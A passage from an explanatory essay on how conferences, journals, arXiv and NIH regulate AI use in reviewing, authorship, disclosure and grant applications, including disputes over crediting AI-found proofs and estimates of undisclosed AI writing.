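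This rule addresses the problem that made Policy B fail. Chairs can compare the original assessment with the polished review to see whether the model changed the judgment or only the English. They can also run a detector on the original, where any AI writing is a breach, so a flag is much easier to interpret than one on the polished review. A dishonest reviewer can still hide AI use altogether or copy a model's opinions by hand. The rule gives honest reviewers extra paperwork, and ICLR suggests that they skip the model and submit their own words.

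Some conferences now produce AI reviews themselves. AAAI, which covers AI research generally, added clearly labelled AI reviews to the human ones in 2026 but left the decisions to people. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported a similar trial and 30% opposed it.

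## Research papers and grants: disclosure, responsibility and limits on volume

The conferences that restrict what reviewers may ask a model usually let authors use one for almost anything, from analysing data to drafting the paper. Most journals also allow authors to do this. They ask authors to state how they used AI and to take responsibility for every error in the paper.

A ban would make less sense for research papers than for exams, which are meant to show what the candidate can do. A doctor reading about a new drug wants to know whether it works. AI also removes language barriers, as Kobak (2026) points out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, so good researchers who write poor English can publish more easily. Nobody could enforce a ban on AI in analysis by reading the paper, because help with an idea or code may leave no trace in the prose.

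However, universities also use papers to decide whom to hire, and funders use them to decide whom to fund, so it matters who did the work.

### What authors have to declare

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher in computer science, requires authors to be identifiable human beings, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes these conditions. A language model therefore cannot be an author. ACM lets people use one to produce text or code if they disclose it, and does not ask them to mention ordinary spelling and grammar correction.

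ICLR, the machine learning conference, was stricter with authors in 2026. It required them to disclose any use of a language model, even to polish the writing, and could reject a paper without review if they hid extensive use. It also held them responsible for any false claim or invented reference that a model put in the paper.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of 2026. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University and board member of a Springer journal, compares a good statement to a methods section. The statement should name the models, identify the theorem or lemma they helped with, and specify whether they were used to explore ideas, prove something or check it.

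In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of AI use, and the essay opens with one. Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, to recall forgotten words from their definitions, and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the prose unaided. A sceptical reader can tell from this to check the examples and references first, which would not have been clear from "AI assisted with this essay".

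### How much authors leave out

Authors declare much less AI use than their prose suggests. Kobak estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained more of the words that language models favour than they otherwise would have. But Epoch AI's Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that only 17% of biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledge using a language model.

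A study discussed in the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) estimated that AI had helped to write more than half of recent astronomy preprints, and that only a tiny fraction of authors had declared it. The blogger, who edits an astrophysics journal, adds that authors who do declare AI use tend to understate it.

Researchers make these estimates by comparing how often certain words appear now with how often they would have appeared without language models. Since November 2022, researchers have been unable to observe the second figure and have had to predict it from earlier trends. The astronomy study warns that every such estimate depends on how they make that prediction. People may also have picked up some of these words from reading AI text. Kobak claims to have an unbiased method, but it too has to separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes in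 language.

The gap between 89% and 17% also exaggerates how many authors broke a rule. The 89% includes papers that a model only polished, which many journals do not ask authors to mention, and the two figures come from different sets of papers. Kobak found that authors were about twice as likely to use a model for a paragraph of the discussion (68%) as for a paragraph of the methods (32%). They may mostly have wanted help with their prose, but they also interpret their results in the discussion, so the model may have helped with some of the thinking.

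The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By late November it was about half, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Mathematicians were using AI more because models had become able to do research mathematics, but they may also have become more open about using it. These counts don't show how much each change contributed to the rise.

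De Bie looked at all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics over five days in September 2026 and recorded what each disclosed.

| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

If none of the 85 papers without a statement on AI use had AI help, the overall share with AI help would be 40%. If all of them did, it would be 96%. The only way to narrow that range is to get a statement from everyone, which is why De Bie wants authors who used no AI to say so too. Springer's compulsory statement could help for the same reason. Authors can now hide AI use by not mentioning it, but they will soon have to lie about it, which fewer people are willing to do.

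De Bie also wrote personally to every paper's authors, around 300 people, and asked them to add or improve a statement. By mid-October, 33 had replied. Several promised to add one, some refused to name the model they had used, and some of the replies were AI-generated.

### What an honest author loses

The main objection to disclosure rules is that honest authors may lose credit. A referee who reads that a model proved the main theorem may think less of the authors, while rivals who don't disclose their use of AI get full credit for their theorems. Writers faced the same problem under the Nebula Awards' first AI rule.

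Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that referees give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. They would credit only what was left, such as choosing the problem, inventing a concept or making the decisive observation. An author would then gain nothing by hiding AI use, because credit would depend on what AI can do and not on what the author admits.

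Referees would find Guo's method very hard to apply because they would have to know what current models can do. An AtCoder administrator with access to one of the best models misjudged what models could do on a single programming problem. The method would also be very harsh on a doctoral student who spent a year on a proof that a new model could produce in an afternoon.

Disclosure among mathematicians rose from 4% to about half in seven months, which probably would not have happened if they had expected an AI statement to ruin a paper. This suggests that the drawbacks of disclosure are tolerable, at least in their field. The evidence is weak, though, because preprints don't have to pass peer review, and an established professor risks less by being honest than a student looking for a first job.

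Universities could reduce that risk by relying less on papers when they hire. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. They want departments to judge candidates partly on talks, discussion and oral examination, not on papers alone. This is much like the University of Sydney's solution for its students, and also takes a lot of staff time. A department with 300 applicants could examine only a shortlist, and it would probably still use papers to choose who is on it.

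### Who signs a proof that AI found

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its paper listed only "OpenAI" as the author. Will Sawin, a professor at Princeton, soon published a paper improving the result. Mathematicians often merge two such papers, but the blog Computational Complexity (2026) offered no answer to how a merged one should be credited, beyond listing Sawin and OpenAI.

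The same blog post suggested that if OpenAI released the model, anyone who used it to solve a problem would have to disclose its role but would not need to list the company as an author, because the model would then be a tool. This rule is simple to apply, but it would make OpenAI's authorship depend on whether the model had been released rather than on what the model contributed.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) reserves credit and responsibility for humans. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to answer for the correctness of their arguments and citations. Because models often reproduce ideas without attribution, it also asks authors to search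 for the original sources and to say in the paper if they cannot find them.

OpenAI rejected this view of authorship in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten more results. The company expressed respect for the declaration's signers but argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Anthropic goes further and lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine.

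The usual argument against naming a model as an author is that it cannot answer for mistakes. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems do not qualify because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them must supervise them, disclose what they did, and respond to concerns others raise. One commenter on Silicon Reckoner argued similarly that whoever gets the credit for a paper should also take the blame. Another saw no reason a person could not list AI as a co-author and take all the responsibility.

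Silicon Reckoner acknowledges that reserving authorship for humans is a political choice and does not follow from the meaning of "author". That seems right. A mathematician who typed one prompt and signed the resulting proof without explanation would mislead colleagues, as OpenAI says. But if only Claude signs, nobody has promised to correct the paper when a reader finds a mistake.

A person could avoid both problems by signing the paper and stating that a model found the proof. But under ACM's conditions, such a paper might have no eligible author. The model is not human, and the person who typed the prompt may not have made a substantial intellectual contribution. ACM does not accept collective authors either, so OpenAI would have to name individuals, as Silicon Reckoner points out. Those individuals would be claiming a contribution that OpenAI has credited to its system. Journals could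 solve this by listing the person who vouches for a paper separately from the person or model that found the result.

### When a computer checks the proof

Readers do not need to trust a proof's author if a computer has checked the proof. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results according to fixed rules. A fairly small program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a model wrote the proof.

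On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), his announcement was four pages long and the Lean proof he published the same day ran to 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. A journal that insisted on human checking could not handle a proof this long, whoever wrote it.

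People still have to check that the theorem in Lean means the same as the theorem in English. The program will accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns about mistakes in this translation. But experts can concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it relies on, which is far less work than reading the whole proof.

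A proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea, so checking it in Lean cannot settle who deserves the credit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then publicly asked whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI said it had not accessed either man's data while pursuing the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company also said it could not entirely rule out an indirect connection through anonymised usage data, though it thought this unlikely.

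Few other researchers can avoid relying on trust in this way. A biologist's conclusion depends on what happened in a laboratory, and no program can confirm that from the paper, so somebody has to vouch for the data.

### Penalties for errors that anyone can check

In May 2026, arXiv, the website where most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post their preprints, said it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI output. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) quotes arXiv's chairman saying that authors have "full responsibility" for what they publish.

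The standard of proof is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). The evidence could be references to papers that do not exist, or a note that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the year ends, the authors can post a paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it, The Aperiodical reports. This second penalty may well hurt more, since people mainly use arXiv to share work before peer review.

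arXiv has avoided most of the problems with AI-text detectors. Anyone can look up a reference, and an accused author can answer the charge by producing the missing paper. Authors who use AI and check its output are safe, so the penalty falls on carelessness and not on the tool. An honest author might still copy a faulty reference from somebody else's bibliography, and moderators will have to distinguish a wrong page number from a paper that never existed.

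The rule will catch only the laziest offenders, because authors can run a program that looks up every reference before they submit, and a paper with invented data and genuine references would pass. arXiv does not seem to have published how many authors it has banned, so it is too early to say whether the threat works.

### Limits on volume

AI would let authors write more papers than other people can read, even if every author were honest. Kusumegi (2025) examined preprints from three repositories, including 1.2 million from arXiv, and found that researchers who started using language models then produced about 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Some might have become more productive anyway, but AI very probably contributed. Semafor mentions a journal whose submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT came out.

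Volunteers screen submissions to arXiv, which received a record 26,000 in September 2025, according to Data & Society. They could once skim abstracts and treat clumsy prose as a warning. Now a meaningless paper can be fluent and full of citations, so they have to read more of it to recognize it. arXiv's rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv restricted computer science review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers. Authors can now post them only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. A model can write these papers without doing an experiment, and AI had made them very quick to produce. Moderators only need to identify what kind of paper it is, without working out whether a person or a model wrote it.

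The restriction also delays good review articles by people who used no AI, sometimes for many months. It transfers part of the work to peer reviewers, who already have too many papers. Authors can try to get around it by adding a small experiment and calling the result research, though that takes more effort than generating a summary.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would limit each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications a year from 25 September. New proposals, renewals and resubmissions all count toward the limit, and a joint application counts against every principal investigator named on it. NIH said that some people were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that this put an unfair strain on its reviewers. One investigator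 had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

Under a separate rule in the same notice, NIH does not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI has substantially developed it or any section of it. NIH said it would use detection software, and that if it discovered such AI use after awarding a grant, it could refer the case for a misconduct investigation or end the grant. Applicants may still use AI for limited help.

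NIH can enforce the cap much more easily than the rule on AI writing, because it only has to count the applications under each name. To enforce the rule on AI writing, it has to decide what "substantially" means and then prove where an idea came from. Detection software cannot prove an idea's origin because it examines only the wording.

A simple calculation shows why even honest researchers might welcome a cap. Suppose *N* investigators compete for *G* grants and each submits *k* equally good applications. Each application succeeds with probability *G*/(*Nk*), so an investigator can expect to win

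*k* × *G*/(*Nk*) = *G*/*N* grants.

If 5,000 investigators compete for 1,000 grants, each can expect 0.2 grants on average whether everybody submits two applications or six, but reviewers have to read 10,000 applications in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Anyone who submits more than the others still improves their own chances, so investigators have a reason to keep adding applications until writing them takes too much effort, and AI has removed much of that effort.

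The cap does hold back some productive researchers. Someone who runs a large laboratory may have ten good projects. If each application had an independent one-in-six chance of success, a scientist who submitted six would have a 67% chance of winning at least one grant, and a scientist who submitted ten would have an 84% chance. Joint applications count against everyone who leads them, so senior scientists may also become reluctant to lead projects with junior colleagues, or may put proposals under a junior colleague's name to get round the limit.

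NIH said that investigators who averaged more than six applications a year submitted only a relatively small share of the total, so these drawbacks affect few people and the cap cannot have reduced the number of applications by much. The cap is more useful as protection against future growth. NIH does not appear to have published an estimate of the cap's effect.

A funder can impose a cap because researchers need its money, but mathematicians have no such hold over AI companies. In October 2026, the Fields Medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised OpenAI for releasing around 700 AI-generated mathematics papers at once. He said they had "annihilated" his field and warned that they could discourage young researchers (International Business Times UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). A journal could refuse to consider more than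 a few of those papers a year, but it could not stop the company from publishing the rest itself.
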